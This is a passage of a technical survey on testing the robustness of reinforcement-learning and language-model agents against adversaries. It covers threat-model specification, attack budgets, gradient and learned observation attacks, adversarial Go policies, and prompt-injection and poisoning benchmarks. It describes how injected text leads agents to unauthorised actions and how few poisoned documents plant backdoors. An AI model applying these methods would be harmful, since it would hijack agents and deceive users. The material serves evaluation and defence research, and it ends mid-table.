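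The access point is the part of the loop that the attacker can change, and the budget limits how much they can change there. In *Evo-Attacker* (2026), the attacker controls the tool results of one agent in a team and may replace at most B of them during a run. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the budget is the number of agents whose observations the attacker can alter, and the experimenters choose those agents at random so that a lucky choice doesn't exaggerate the damage. The result is an average risk, and an attacker who picks the victims may be able to do much more damage. Some budgets are soft. The reward poisoner in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) is penalized for exceeding its budget but not prevented from doing so, so the tester should report the amount used as well as the limit.

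Timing covers when the attacker acts and what they know by then. In *CIVA* (2026), the attacker must alter each video frame before the agent's next step, using only the frames so far. An attacker who could study the whole episode first could pick the most damaging moment to attack. Some poisoning attacks allow this. In SleeperNets, an earlier method described in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), the attacker waits until a training episode is over, then decides which of its steps to poison before the agent learns from them.

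The last field is the attacker's ability to adapt, and "adaptive" has several meanings. The reward poisoner above counts as adaptive if it uses the agent's past interactions. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* defines an adaptive attacker as one who knows which defence the agent has. Ma and colleagues' attacker does not know the defence, but revises the injection after seeing how often it worked. A specification should therefore state what the attacker sees between attempts, what they may then change, and whether they know the defence.

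### Two adversaries written out

The table gives the six fields for two published attacks. *CS-GBA* (2026) poisons a fixed log of experience that an agent learns from offline. Hofer and colleagues' black-box attack is the evasion case.

| Field | Poisoning an offline dataset (*CS-GBA*) | Prompt injection (Hofer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Low return when the trigger is present | One unauthorised action, such as sending an email |
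| Knowledge | The clean dataset, and a policy and value estimates trained on it | Prompt templates and tool descriptions, the model's replies, and either the user's exact task or a sample of similar ones |
| Access point | The recorded experience, then the trained agent's observations, to show the trigger | Text in emails, files or web pages that the agent reads |
| Budget | 5% of the dataset | A search up to five levels deep that keeps at most eight candidates per level, run four times |
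| Timing | Poison once, before training; show the trigger at regular intervals or in one continuous burst | Plant the text before the agent starts its task |
| Ability to adapt | None once training starts | Rewrites the text after seeing the agent's reply and tool calls; the final text then stays fixed for six trials |

Filling in the table reveals assumptions that are easy to overlook. The poisoner needs access twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to show the agent the trigger that activates it. The prompt injector needs a copy of the agent to practise on, which is easy to get for an open model but may be hard to get for a company's internal assistant.

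The budget row also matters when comparing attacks. *CS-GBA* compares its method at a 5% budget with an earlier attack, BAFFLE, at 10%. If the new attack does more damage, its smaller budget strengthens the case that it is better, but if it does less, it is unclear whether the method or the budget is responsible.

### Why budgets in different units don't compare

Attackers' budgets are measured in pixels, documents, queries or money, and these units cannot be converted into one another. Even budgets of the same kind may not be comparable across environments. The attack on robot controllers changes each raw sensor reading by at most ε, and a change of 0.1 may be trivial for a distance in metres but large for a joint angle in radians.

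Stating the poisoning budget as a share of the training data can also mislead. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. Larger models train on more text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest's. An experimenter who set the budget at 0.0035% for both models would allow about 5,500 documents against the largest, and could wrongly conclude that larger models are easier to poison.

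The number of documents is not a universal unit either. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a large model to steal data. The number of documents also doesn't show how much it costs to plant them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That is roughly 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. Altering 40,000 records in a hospital's private database would be harder.

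One solution is to measure all attacks in a common unit. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the floating-point operations (FLOPs) that an attacker needs. It studies jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a chatbot produce forbidden content, rather than attacks on agents, but the operations would be counted the same way. A forward pass through a model with N parameters and L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and the total includes the target, any model that writes the attacks and the model that judges the replies. The table shows the average compute needed to reach a 50% success rate against two sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations.

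| Attack | 0.5B model | 7B model | Increase | Success after ten queries, 0.5B and 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, which searches with gradients | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% and 73% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% and 97% |
| JailBroken, which tries ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% and 94% |

Attacks with the same query budget can use very different amounts of compute. All three attacks had ten queries, but on the 7B model GCG used about 18 times as much compute as the templates.

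A forward pass through a 7B model takes 14 times as much compute as one through a 0.5B model, regardless of robustness, so the twentyfold increase for GCG does not mean that the larger model is twenty times as robust. The totals are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A single call to the 8B judge, which reads about 2,000 tokens, should take around 30 trillion operations, more than the totals reported for the templates on either model. The ratios between attacks are probably more reliable than the totals.

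Compute also leaves out some kinds of attacker effort entirely. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that an attacker who copies a ready-made jailbreak from a list would be recorded as using no compute. Compute also excludes the effort of getting a poisoned file into a company's training data.

When budgets can't be compared on a common scale, a dose-response curve still helps. The experimenter repeats the test at several budgets b and plots Y(e, a_b, m), where a_b is the same adversary with budget b. The curve shows whether a chosen budget lies on a steep or flat part. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) plots one for a small decision process in which the attacker makes the agent mistake one set of dynamics for another. Damage rises until the budget reaches 0.711 and then stays constant,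 so testers who chose budgets of 1 and 2 would measure the same damage and might conclude that budget doesn't matter.

The ranking of two models can also change with the attacker's compute budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B resisted PAIR better than a version with extra safety training when the attacker had little compute, but worse when the attacker had more. A test at one budget would show only one of these rankings.

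Budgets in different units are easier to compare as ratios between agents. If agent B withstands twice the pixel change that agent A does and three times as many poisoned documents, the ratios are 2 and 3, without units, and B is more robust to both attacks. These ratios don't measure which attack is easier to carry out.

### How much should the attacker know?

In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. Security researchers still agree, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), because relying mainly on secrecy gives a system's owners false confidence, and closed designs tend to end up weaker. The same assumption is useful in robustness tests because an agent that withstands a strong attacker who knows its design should also withstand attackers who know less, whereas a result obtained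 only against an ignorant attacker may no longer hold once somebody leaks the system prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* also gives its attackers large amounts of compute, because it tests whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break.

Other researchers think such attackers are more powerful than real ones. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. All six attack types they asked about were possible in practice, but research papers often assumed attackers could alter more training data, or send more queries, than companies allow. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable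 Objectives* (2025) treats unconstrained attackers as a sanity check rather than a realistic threat, because they can usually get past any defence. Tests with such attackers also cannot rank agents if every agent fails every time.

The survey is weaker evidence about language-model agents. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and an agent that reads email takes input from strangers by design. The finding about training data may also matter less for models trained on web text, where poisoning a tiny share of the data can be enough for an attack to succeed.

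The two positions conflict less than they seem. Kerckhoffs wanted the design to be safe to reveal, but still allowed a secret key. For an agent, the design includes the architecture, the training algorithm, the prompt templates, the tool descriptions and the type of defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends assuming that attackers at least know the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. The user's next request is more like a key, because it changes every time and the attacker usually can't look it up. Weights on a well-guarded server are a borderline case, since one theft would expose them permanently.

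A reasonable default is therefore to assume that the attacker knows the design, start with a realistic budget, and raise it until the agent fails. Results at low budgets help to estimate everyday risk, and results at high budgets test claims of robustness. How much it helps to make an attack slower or more expensive depends on what the attacker stands to gain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not increased robustness. Few attackers would be put off by ten seconds, but a rise from a thousand dollars to ten thousand could well deter them.

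### Choosing environments

Environments should differ in features likely to change an attack's effect, such as the size of the observation. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by a weighted sum of its observations, Σ wᵢoᵢ. An attacker who can change each oᵢ by at most ε can shift the sum by up to ε Σ |wᵢ|, so for weights of a given typical size the shift grows with the number of inputs. The standard CartPole task, balancing a pole on a cart, has four inputs, while the 64 × 64 colour images that the agent in *CIVA* receives have 12,288. Real networks are not linear and may learn smaller weights when they have more inputs, but a test on CartPole alone gives little idea of how an agent with a camera would do under attack.

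The share of an episode that a fixed budget covers depends on the horizon, or number of steps in the episode. Five false observations are a quarter of a 20-step episode but half a percent of a 1,000-step one. An early mistake also has more time to do harm in a longer episode.

Reward density matters for both kinds of attack. If the agent earns reward at every step, its return shows partial damage. If it gets a single 0 or 1 at the end, the experimenter needs many more episodes to measure the damage. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error after 100 episodes is 5 percentage points. In a poisoning attack, falsifying that one final reward changes what the agent learns from the whole episode, whereas one false reward among hundreds may have little effect.

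Environments also differ in how easily an agent can recover from a mistake. An agent that loses a point in Pong can win the next one, but a payment to a thief is permanent. Testing agents only in environments where every mistake is reversible will make them look safer than they would be in a bank.

The environments should resemble those where the agent will be used. Schott and colleagues define robustness as the average return over the environments that an agent is likely to meet in deployment, which the developer usually doesn't know during training. A simulator differs somewhat from all of them, a difference researchers call the reality gap.

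Attack success can vary widely between similar-looking environments. When Hofer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the attacker's instruction undisguised, the attack succeeded about 25% of the time in AgentDojo's Slack suite, about 20% in banking, and almost never in workspace or travel. An evaluator who tested only workspace tasks would have reported that the undisguised instruction was harmless. Optimised attacks raised the rates, but Slack remained the most vulnerable suite.

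### A fixed list or a sample

The choice of environments also determines how far the results generalise. If the experimenter cares only about four particular environments, those four are a fixed list, and the only uncertainty comes from the trials within them. If the four stand for a larger population, such as all office software, the differences between environments are a source of uncertainty too. With n_e environments drawn at random, the variance of the average result is

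σ²_e/n_e + σ²_trial/(n_e k),

where σ²_e is the variance between environments, σ²_trial is the variance between trials in one environment, and k is the number of trials in each. More trials shrink only the second term. For a fixed list, the first term drops out.

When Sakib and colleagues moved their attack from tool outputs to tool descriptions, its success rate against GPT-4.1 fell in all four AgentDojo suites, by 17 to 92 percentage points. The fall in those suites is beyond serious doubt. If the suites were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for the average change in that population would run from a fall of 99 points to a rise of 3. The suites were not chosen at random, so even this wide interval understates the uncertainty about other kinds of software.

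### Generated environments

Writing environments by hand is slow, so most tests use only a few. Several groups now use language models to generate test material, but the kind of material varies.

| System | What it generates | How the attack reaches the agent | How it checks success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoDojo* | Attacks, within existing environments | Text in tool results | Programmed checks |
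| *ToolHazard* | Environments, tasks and attacks | Text in tool results | Programmed checks that a language model wrote |
| *DREAM* | Chains of attacks across simulated environments | Prompts sent to the agent | A language model's judgement |

AutoDojo keeps the tasks from six existing suites but replaces their fixed injections with ones that a language model improves over six rounds. Ma and colleagues found that fixed injections often made defences look stronger than they were. They also sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open, a feature of the environment that few testers vary. In some tasks the user specifies everything ("change my address to…"), in others the agent has to look up a detail ("pay the bill in this file"), and in the rest the user hands over the decision ("do everything on my to-do list"). Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed injections succeeded in 87.5% of cases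 when the user handed over the decision, but in only 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of task. A test set of precise requests would therefore understate the risk to users who delegate more.

Generated attacks are sometimes weaker than existing ones. AutoDojo requires each new injection to differ from the ones it started with, and in some cases, mostly with weak defences, the old injection worked better. Testers should run both and keep the stronger one.

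*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang et al., 2026) uses language models to generate its environments. One model reads example tasks, works out what software they would need, and writes it as a working program with tools and stored data. Two more models test the program, and another looks for text fields that an attacker could write to and the agent would later read. The benchmark has 28 environments, 87 tasks and 512 tools. Its tasks take 15.6 steps on average, compared with 4.2 in AgentDojo. Attacks worked better when the agent encountered them early in the task, and when the attack text was in the last field of a tool's response. They also worked better in plain text than in structured formats such as JSON.

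The style of the injection mattered even more. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 1.2% against an older style of injection and 59.1% against one aimed at its choice of tools. ToolHazard gives each attack partial credit for the conditions it fulfils, so its rates are not quite the share of attacks that succeeded. Mou and colleagues kept only environments with an injection point that the agent reaches during its task. The rates therefore apply to environments that are open to attack, not to office software in general, and Mou and colleagues caution against reading the rates as estimates of risk in production.

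*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has by far the most environments, with 349. Lu and colleagues built 1,986 small attacks for these environments and had a language model combine them into chains of up to five steps, using what it learned in one environment to attack in another. Across 12 models, between 24% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 83% (Qwen3-235B) of the individual attack steps succeeded. The damage was much more severe in longer chains. But when a planned five-step chain failed, Lu and colleagues recorded only its longest successful part, so the long chains in their data are the ones that worked, which could explain some of the difference.

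DREAM also tests a different adversary, one that sends prompts directly to the agent, as a malicious user would. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether an email could hijack the agent. Because a language model judges the outcome, some recorded successes may be attacks that would have failed in real software. DREAM's 349 environments cover a wider range of situations, but tests in 28 working programs are better evidence of what an agent would do.

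### Choosing agents

An agent's robustness can depend on its learning algorithm, architecture, size, training data and random seed. To find out which of these factors matter, the experimenter has to change one at a time, and then repeat the comparison under other adversaries and in other environments. Commercial models usually differ in all of these factors, so comparing two of them can show which is more robust but not why.

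Comparisons within a model family are cleaner because fewer attributes vary. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The versions had the same architecture and size but came from successive stages of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the template attack succeeded 50% of the time within ten queries. The rate was 67% after further training on human preferences, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Describing the agent only as "Tulu 3, 8B" would therefore have omitted its training stage, the attribute that mattered most.

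The effect of training can also depend on the adversary. The extra safety training for Qwen3-4B cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings of odd tokens.

The seed is treated separately because it is not a design choice. Differences in robustness between agents that differ only in their seeds are due to chance, and a difference between two algorithms means little unless it is larger than these. Experiments on a single pretrained agent, such as the one in *CIVA*, can show that the agent is vulnerable, but not that its learning algorithm generally produces vulnerable agents.

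Agents should also be about equally competent if their robustness is to be compared. An under-trained PPO agent may lose little return under attack only because it earned little without one. Hofer and colleagues found that Gemma3-4B resisted injections better than Qwen3-4B but completed fewer of the users' own tasks, so it may have been worse at following instructions from anyone. In ToolHazard, Qwen3-4B was among the models that attackers hijacked least often, but it completed only about 40% of its ordinary tasks.

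For control agents, the experimenter can save copies of each agent throughout training and compare those with similar clean performance. For language-model agents, AgentDojo also runs each attacker's task as an ordinary user request, which checks whether the agent is able to do it. Suppose agent A completes 90% of the attacker's tasks when a user asks for them openly and 27% when an injection does, while agent B completes 40% and 20%. B has the lower attack success rate, but it completed half as many tasks under injection as when asked openly, while A completed less than a third as many. If B's developer makes it more capable without making it more cautious, B could easily become the more dangerous of the two.

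This adjustment is for explaining robustness, but someone choosing an agent to deploy should still look at the unadjusted rates and how much useful work each agent does.

### A specification to fill in

One copy of this form describes one cell. Copies for two cells should differ only in the fields that the experimenter means to vary.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence that the experiment should support or refute |
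| Environment: identity | Name, version, number of tasks and any changes to them |
| Environment: features | Observation size, horizon, reward density, and which mistakes the agent can undo |
| Environment: selection | Fixed list or sample; if a sample, the population and how the experimenter drew it |
| Environment: deployment | The real setting it stands for, and the known differences |
| Adversary: goal | Lower return, a target action or policy, or a chosen task; any need for concealment |
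| Adversary: knowledge | What they know of the weights, outputs, training data, defence and user's task; any surrogate |
| Adversary: access point | Each channel they can change, in training and afterwards |
| Adversary: budget | The limit and its unit, the amount actually spent, and the other budgets for the curve |
| Adversary: timing | When they act, and what they have seen by then |
| Adversary: ability to adapt | What they see between attempts, what they can revise, and how many attempts they get |
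| Agent: design | Learning algorithm, architecture, size, training data and stage, and any defence |
| Agent: seeds | Number of training runs, or "one finished agent" |
| Agent: competence | Clean performance and, for a chosen task, the success rate when a user asks openly |
| Outcome | The measure Y, who or what checks it, and the number of trials |

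## Testing evasion on control and game-playing agents

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot from the MuJoCo collection that earns reward mainly by running forwards. At each step its policy receives 111 numbers describing the robot's body and chooses how hard to turn each joint. To find out how well a trained Ant agent resists false sensor readings, a tester can proceed in this order:

1. Freeze the agent.
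2. Measure its clean performance.
3. Add random noise of the same size as the planned attack.
4. Run the attack.
5. Repeat it at higher budgets.
6. Check that the attack is working.

Control software usually rescales each reading by its running mean and standard deviation. The tester must freeze these statistics along with the network's weights, or the attacker's false readings will gradually change the agent. Rescaling also allows the same attack limit to apply to distances and angles. A limit of ε = 0.15 lets the attacker change every reading by up to 0.15 standard deviations. The tester should also decide whether the agent samples its actions at random or always takes the most likely one.

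Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested evasion attacks on an Ant agent trained with PPO. Without an attack, its return averaged 5,687 over 50 episodes, with a standard error of about 107. Random noise limited to ε = 0.15 lowered the average to 5,261, a 7% drop. Their strongest attack, under the same limit, lowered it to −872 because the robot ran backwards.

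Testing an agent with random noise helps show whether it is vulnerable to adversaries or just to bad sensors. Noise alone cut the return of Hopper, a one-legged robot, by a third, from 3,167 to 2,101. The noise also has to be as large as the attack. Many attacks move every reading by exactly ε, but noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε. Adding +ε or −ε at random to each reading is a fairer control.

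### False observations and gradient attacks

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) gives the standard description of these attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary ν and a set B(s) of false states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The agent receives ν(s) and draws its action from π(u | ν(s)), but the environment transitions from s. For example, a car with a falsified GPS reading still moves from its true position. B(s) is usually a box containing every state whose readings all lie within ε of the true ones.

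The attacker now needs a way to choose a point in the box. Gradient attacks start from a score J(o) that rises as the observation o becomes more harmful. The single-step attack computes the gradient of J once and moves every reading by ε in the direction that raises it:

õ = o + ε · sign(∇J(o)).

For an agent that decides by a weighted sum of its observations, this finds the best point in the box. Real networks curve, so the iterated attack takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

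oₖ₊₁ = Π[oₖ + α · sign(∇J(oₖ))],

where Π moves any reading that has strayed outside the box back to its edge. Ten steps with α = ε/10 is a common choice.

The difficult part is choosing the attack's objective, J. In their attack on Atari agents, Huang and colleagues lowered the probability of the agent's preferred action. A critic attack uses an estimate of Q to search for a false state ŝ that makes the agent take an action with a low value in the true state s, Q(s, π(ŝ)). In 2020 Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version mistakenly computed Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value the action would have if the false state were real, even though the agent takes the action in the true state.

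They also proposed an action-difference attack, which needs no critic. It makes the agent's distribution over actions as different as possible from its distribution without the attack. This J, the difference between the two distributions, is zero at the true observation and can't go below zero, so its gradient there is zero too. A search that starts from the true observation therefore never moves unless the attacker first adds some noise. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the original code for a defence that uses the same search had an error in this noise, so the search hardly left its starting point in early training. Most later codebases built on that code and inherited the error.

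### Why the worst mistake now may not be the worst overall

Even with a perfect Q, an attacker who makes the agent take the lowest-valued action at every step may not minimise the return. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where Q is 10 for the main road, 0 for stopping for good, and 8 for a cliff path, which the robot walks safely if nobody interferes later. An attacker who minimises Q makes the robot stop. An attacker who plans ahead sends it to the cliff path, then uses another false observation to make it step over the edge, for a return of −100.

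An action-difference attack can also fail by producing a large but harmless change in action, such as swerving on an empty road, because J does not include the consequences. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) sorted the existing step-by-step attacks into four types in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* and proved that each type can miss the strongest adversary.

### The attacker's own decision process

If the victim's policy is fixed, planning ahead is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for the attacker. The attacker's state is the true state s, an action is a false state ŝ from B(s), and the reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed. The victim's policy becomes part of the dynamics, so the next state has probability

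P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σᵤ π(u | ŝ) P(s′ | s, u).

The return that the victim gets under the best possible attack, V*, therefore satisfies a Bellman equation:

V*(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵤ π(u | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, u) [R(s, u) + γV*(s′)].

The V* on the right changes the result at the junction because it gives the value of the cliff path assuming the attack will continue. The argument assumes that the victim has no memory; if it had one, the attacker's state would have to include it.

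The equation can be solved exactly if the environment is small enough. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 for a grid in which the adversary could shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap, although its policy was optimal without an attack and used no neural network, so neural networks are not the only cause of such failures.

For larger tasks, the method now known as SA-RL trains the attacker with PPO. It needs no gradients from the victim, but it has to run the victim many times and observe its rewards. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) object that an outsider would not know the rewards used in training. Their attacker receives only whether the victim succeeded, plus a bonus for exploring. It still cut the performance of agents trained with WocaR, a robust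 training method, by 34 to 54% on four tasks.

SA-RL also has to learn a change to every reading, which is hard when the observation is an image. PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues introduced, splits the attack into two steps. A learned component, called the director, chooses how the victim's action should change, and a gradient search then finds a false observation that produces this change. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has far less to learn than an attacker that must choose every pixel. However, PA-AD needs access to the victim's network.

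Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on four PPO agents. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Robust Sarsa is a critic attack in which the attacker trains a new, smoother estimate of Q for the frozen policy.

| Task | ε | Clean | Noise | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
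| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both learned attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD, beat both gradient attacks on every task. On Ant, PA-AD did more than twice as much damage as the action-difference attack. SA-RL and PA-AD have the same optimum in theory, but each did clearly better than the other on at least one task, so neither reliably finds it.

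The difference was larger on images. Against a deep Q-network playing Pong, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.0002, PA-AD lowered the score from 21 to −21, the worst possible. Huang and colleagues' gradient attack lowered it to −10, and SA-RL, with as many training steps as PA-AD, lowered it only to 20. Like Huang and colleagues' smallest changes, these would be rounded away in an 8-bit image, so the test doesn't represent an attack through a real camera. The comparison needs a small ε, however, because at ε = 1/255 a ten-step gradient attack lowered another Pong agent's score to −21, and a better attack could not have lowered it further.

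PA-AD also showed that agents earlier researchers had trained to be robust were more vulnerable than they had appeared under SA-RL. One Ant agent's return was 3,765 under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD. Another's fell from 2,511 to −1,296.

### When the attacker is another player

Attackers usually can't edit another agent's sensor readings, but they can choose how to behave in front of it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) on simulated robots that had learned to wrestle, block and kick by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. If the victim's policy is held fixed, the two-player game becomes a one-player decision process, and PPO can train an opponent for it. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

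| Game | What the adversary did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to get past a blocker | Lay on the ground in a contorted position | Won 86% of games; an ordinary blocker won 47% |
| Kick and Defend: a penalty shootout | Never stood up | Beat the rates of ordinary goalkeepers against most kickers |
| Sumo Humans: the first to fall loses | Knelt in the centre | One victim fell over in 88% of games; against the other two it won 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents |
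| Sumo Ants: the same game with four-legged bodies | Found no effective strategy | Did poorly |

Gleave and colleagues tested how an adversarial blocker could beat a runner without ever standing up. They replaced the runner's reading of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. This made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, however, the blinded runner won 99% of games, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner observed.

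Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result either. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. In Kick and Defend they won as many as 30 to 50%, so part of the adversary's success there may have come from kickers that would have missed anyway.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims in Sumo Ants resisted the attack because the adversary controls fewer of their inputs, 15 joint positions instead of 24. This fits results on classifiers, but an ant also has four legs and is harder to topple than a humanoid. Varying the number of visible joints on one body would separate the two explanations. Gleave and colleagues also changed the sumo rules so that a player who fell before being touched lost, where the original game gave a draw. Under the original rule, the victims had less reason to learn to avoid the failure that the adversary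 exploited.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported a success rate of 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass for an adversary that learned to intercept the runner. They describe this as better than Gleave and colleagues' method, but Gleave and colleagues had published a rate of 86%. Either the rerun of the older attack was weaker than the original or the conditions differed, so a tester who uses an older attack as a baseline should check that it reproduces its published result.

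### Beating KataGo

The wrestling robots were far from the best possible players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether much stronger agents had the same problem by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends largely on the number of positions it examines per move, called visits. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

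Wang and colleagues first trained their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved, because an untrained adversary would lose every game against a strong version and learn little. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first successful adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

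The trick depended on a technicality of the scoring rules, and a simple ban on early passing stopped it. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

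| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but at 10 million visits a move can take over an hour on a good home computer. The win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so its 95% interval runs from about 58 to 84%.

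A better Go program could also beat KataGo without revealing a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by showing that their adversaries lost to human amateurs. They also recorded the compute used, so that readers could see the attack had not succeeded simply by using more compute than its target.

An adversary's win rate against programs it wasn't trained to beat can understate their vulnerability. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because its play was fitted to KataGo's replies. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the ring strategy, and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without help from a computer. Other players later used the strategy against ELF OpenGo. KataGo's developers have since trained the program on such positions, which stopped this adversary but not a retrained one.

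### Agents with world models

Most early attacks targeted policies that map an observation almost directly to an action. Many newer control agents also have a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change, so they can train on imagined episodes as well as real ones. These agents condense each camera image into a latent state, a short internal description that they update at each step. A false image can corrupt the latent state and so affect decisions after the attack has stopped.

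In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such agents. They tested four variants of Dreamer, a world-model agent, on ten robot-arm tasks and ten tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. They attacked the agents with random noise and five gradient attacks, each with a different J. The table shows how often each attack was the strongest across the 80 pairs of agent and task.

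| What J rewards | Strongest in |
|---|---|
| A low estimate of future return | 32 pairs |
| A more random choice of action | 28 pairs |
| A different choice of action | 12 pairs |
| A latent state far from its clean value | 4 pairs |
| A mismatch between the latent state that the image implies and the one predicted | 4 pairs |

The success of the first attack is surprising. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had argued in 2020 that minimising the value estimate of the false state is the wrong objective, for the same reason that Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) is. Such attacks often failed on PPO agents. On HalfCheetah, a critic attack left the agent with a higher return (5,761) than random noise did. Dreamer's value estimate guides its training, but a separate network chooses its actions, so a corrupted estimate should not by itself change what a trained agent does. Perhaps an image that suggests imminent failure makes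 the agent attempt an unnecessary recovery. An attack that often fails on one kind of agent can still be the most effective one on another.

To compare agents, Zhang, Tan and colleagues averaged performance over a range of budgets, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score at every budget. R2-Dreamer was the most robust and Dreamer-Pro the least. On the walking and balancing tasks, the four agents scored between 0.597 and 0.819 under random noise, which served as the control. Under the mismatch attack, each scored 50 to 51% of its own noise result. At least for that attack, Dreamer-Pro's low score therefore seems to come from a general sensitivity to disturbed images, which better cameras or more varied training images might reduce.

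Attacking the first half of an episode did more harm than attacking the second half. Under the mismatch attack, Dreamer scored 0.748 on four tasks when the attack covered the first half and 0.802 when it covered the second. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the latent state. But an early mistake also has more of the episode left to affect, even for an agent without memory. Resetting the latent state when the attack stops would show how much of the damage comes from persistent errors.

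All five attacks choose each false image without planning for later steps. SA-RL and PA-AD far outdid such attacks on older agents, so the benchmark probably overstates how well these agents would hold up against a learned attacker.

### Robust training against thousands of attackers

The strength of a learned attacker depends on training settings such as the learning rate. Earlier researchers typically tried between 30 and about 200 attackers on each agent. In September 2026 Andam and colleagues used 2,328: 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 versions of Robust Sarsa. They found that the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent were rarely among the best against another. Testing a new agent with settings copied from an earlier paper can therefore make it look more robust than it is.

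They applied this test to six robust training methods, including their own, Advis. Advis computes how far a false observation could push the agent's action, then reweights ordinary training episodes to estimate the worst-case return. SA-Reg penalises the policy for reacting to small changes in its input, and the two ATLA methods train the agent against SA-RL or PA-AD attackers. Radial and WocaR use computed limits on the network's output. Each entry gives the clean return, then the return under the strongest attacker.

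| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
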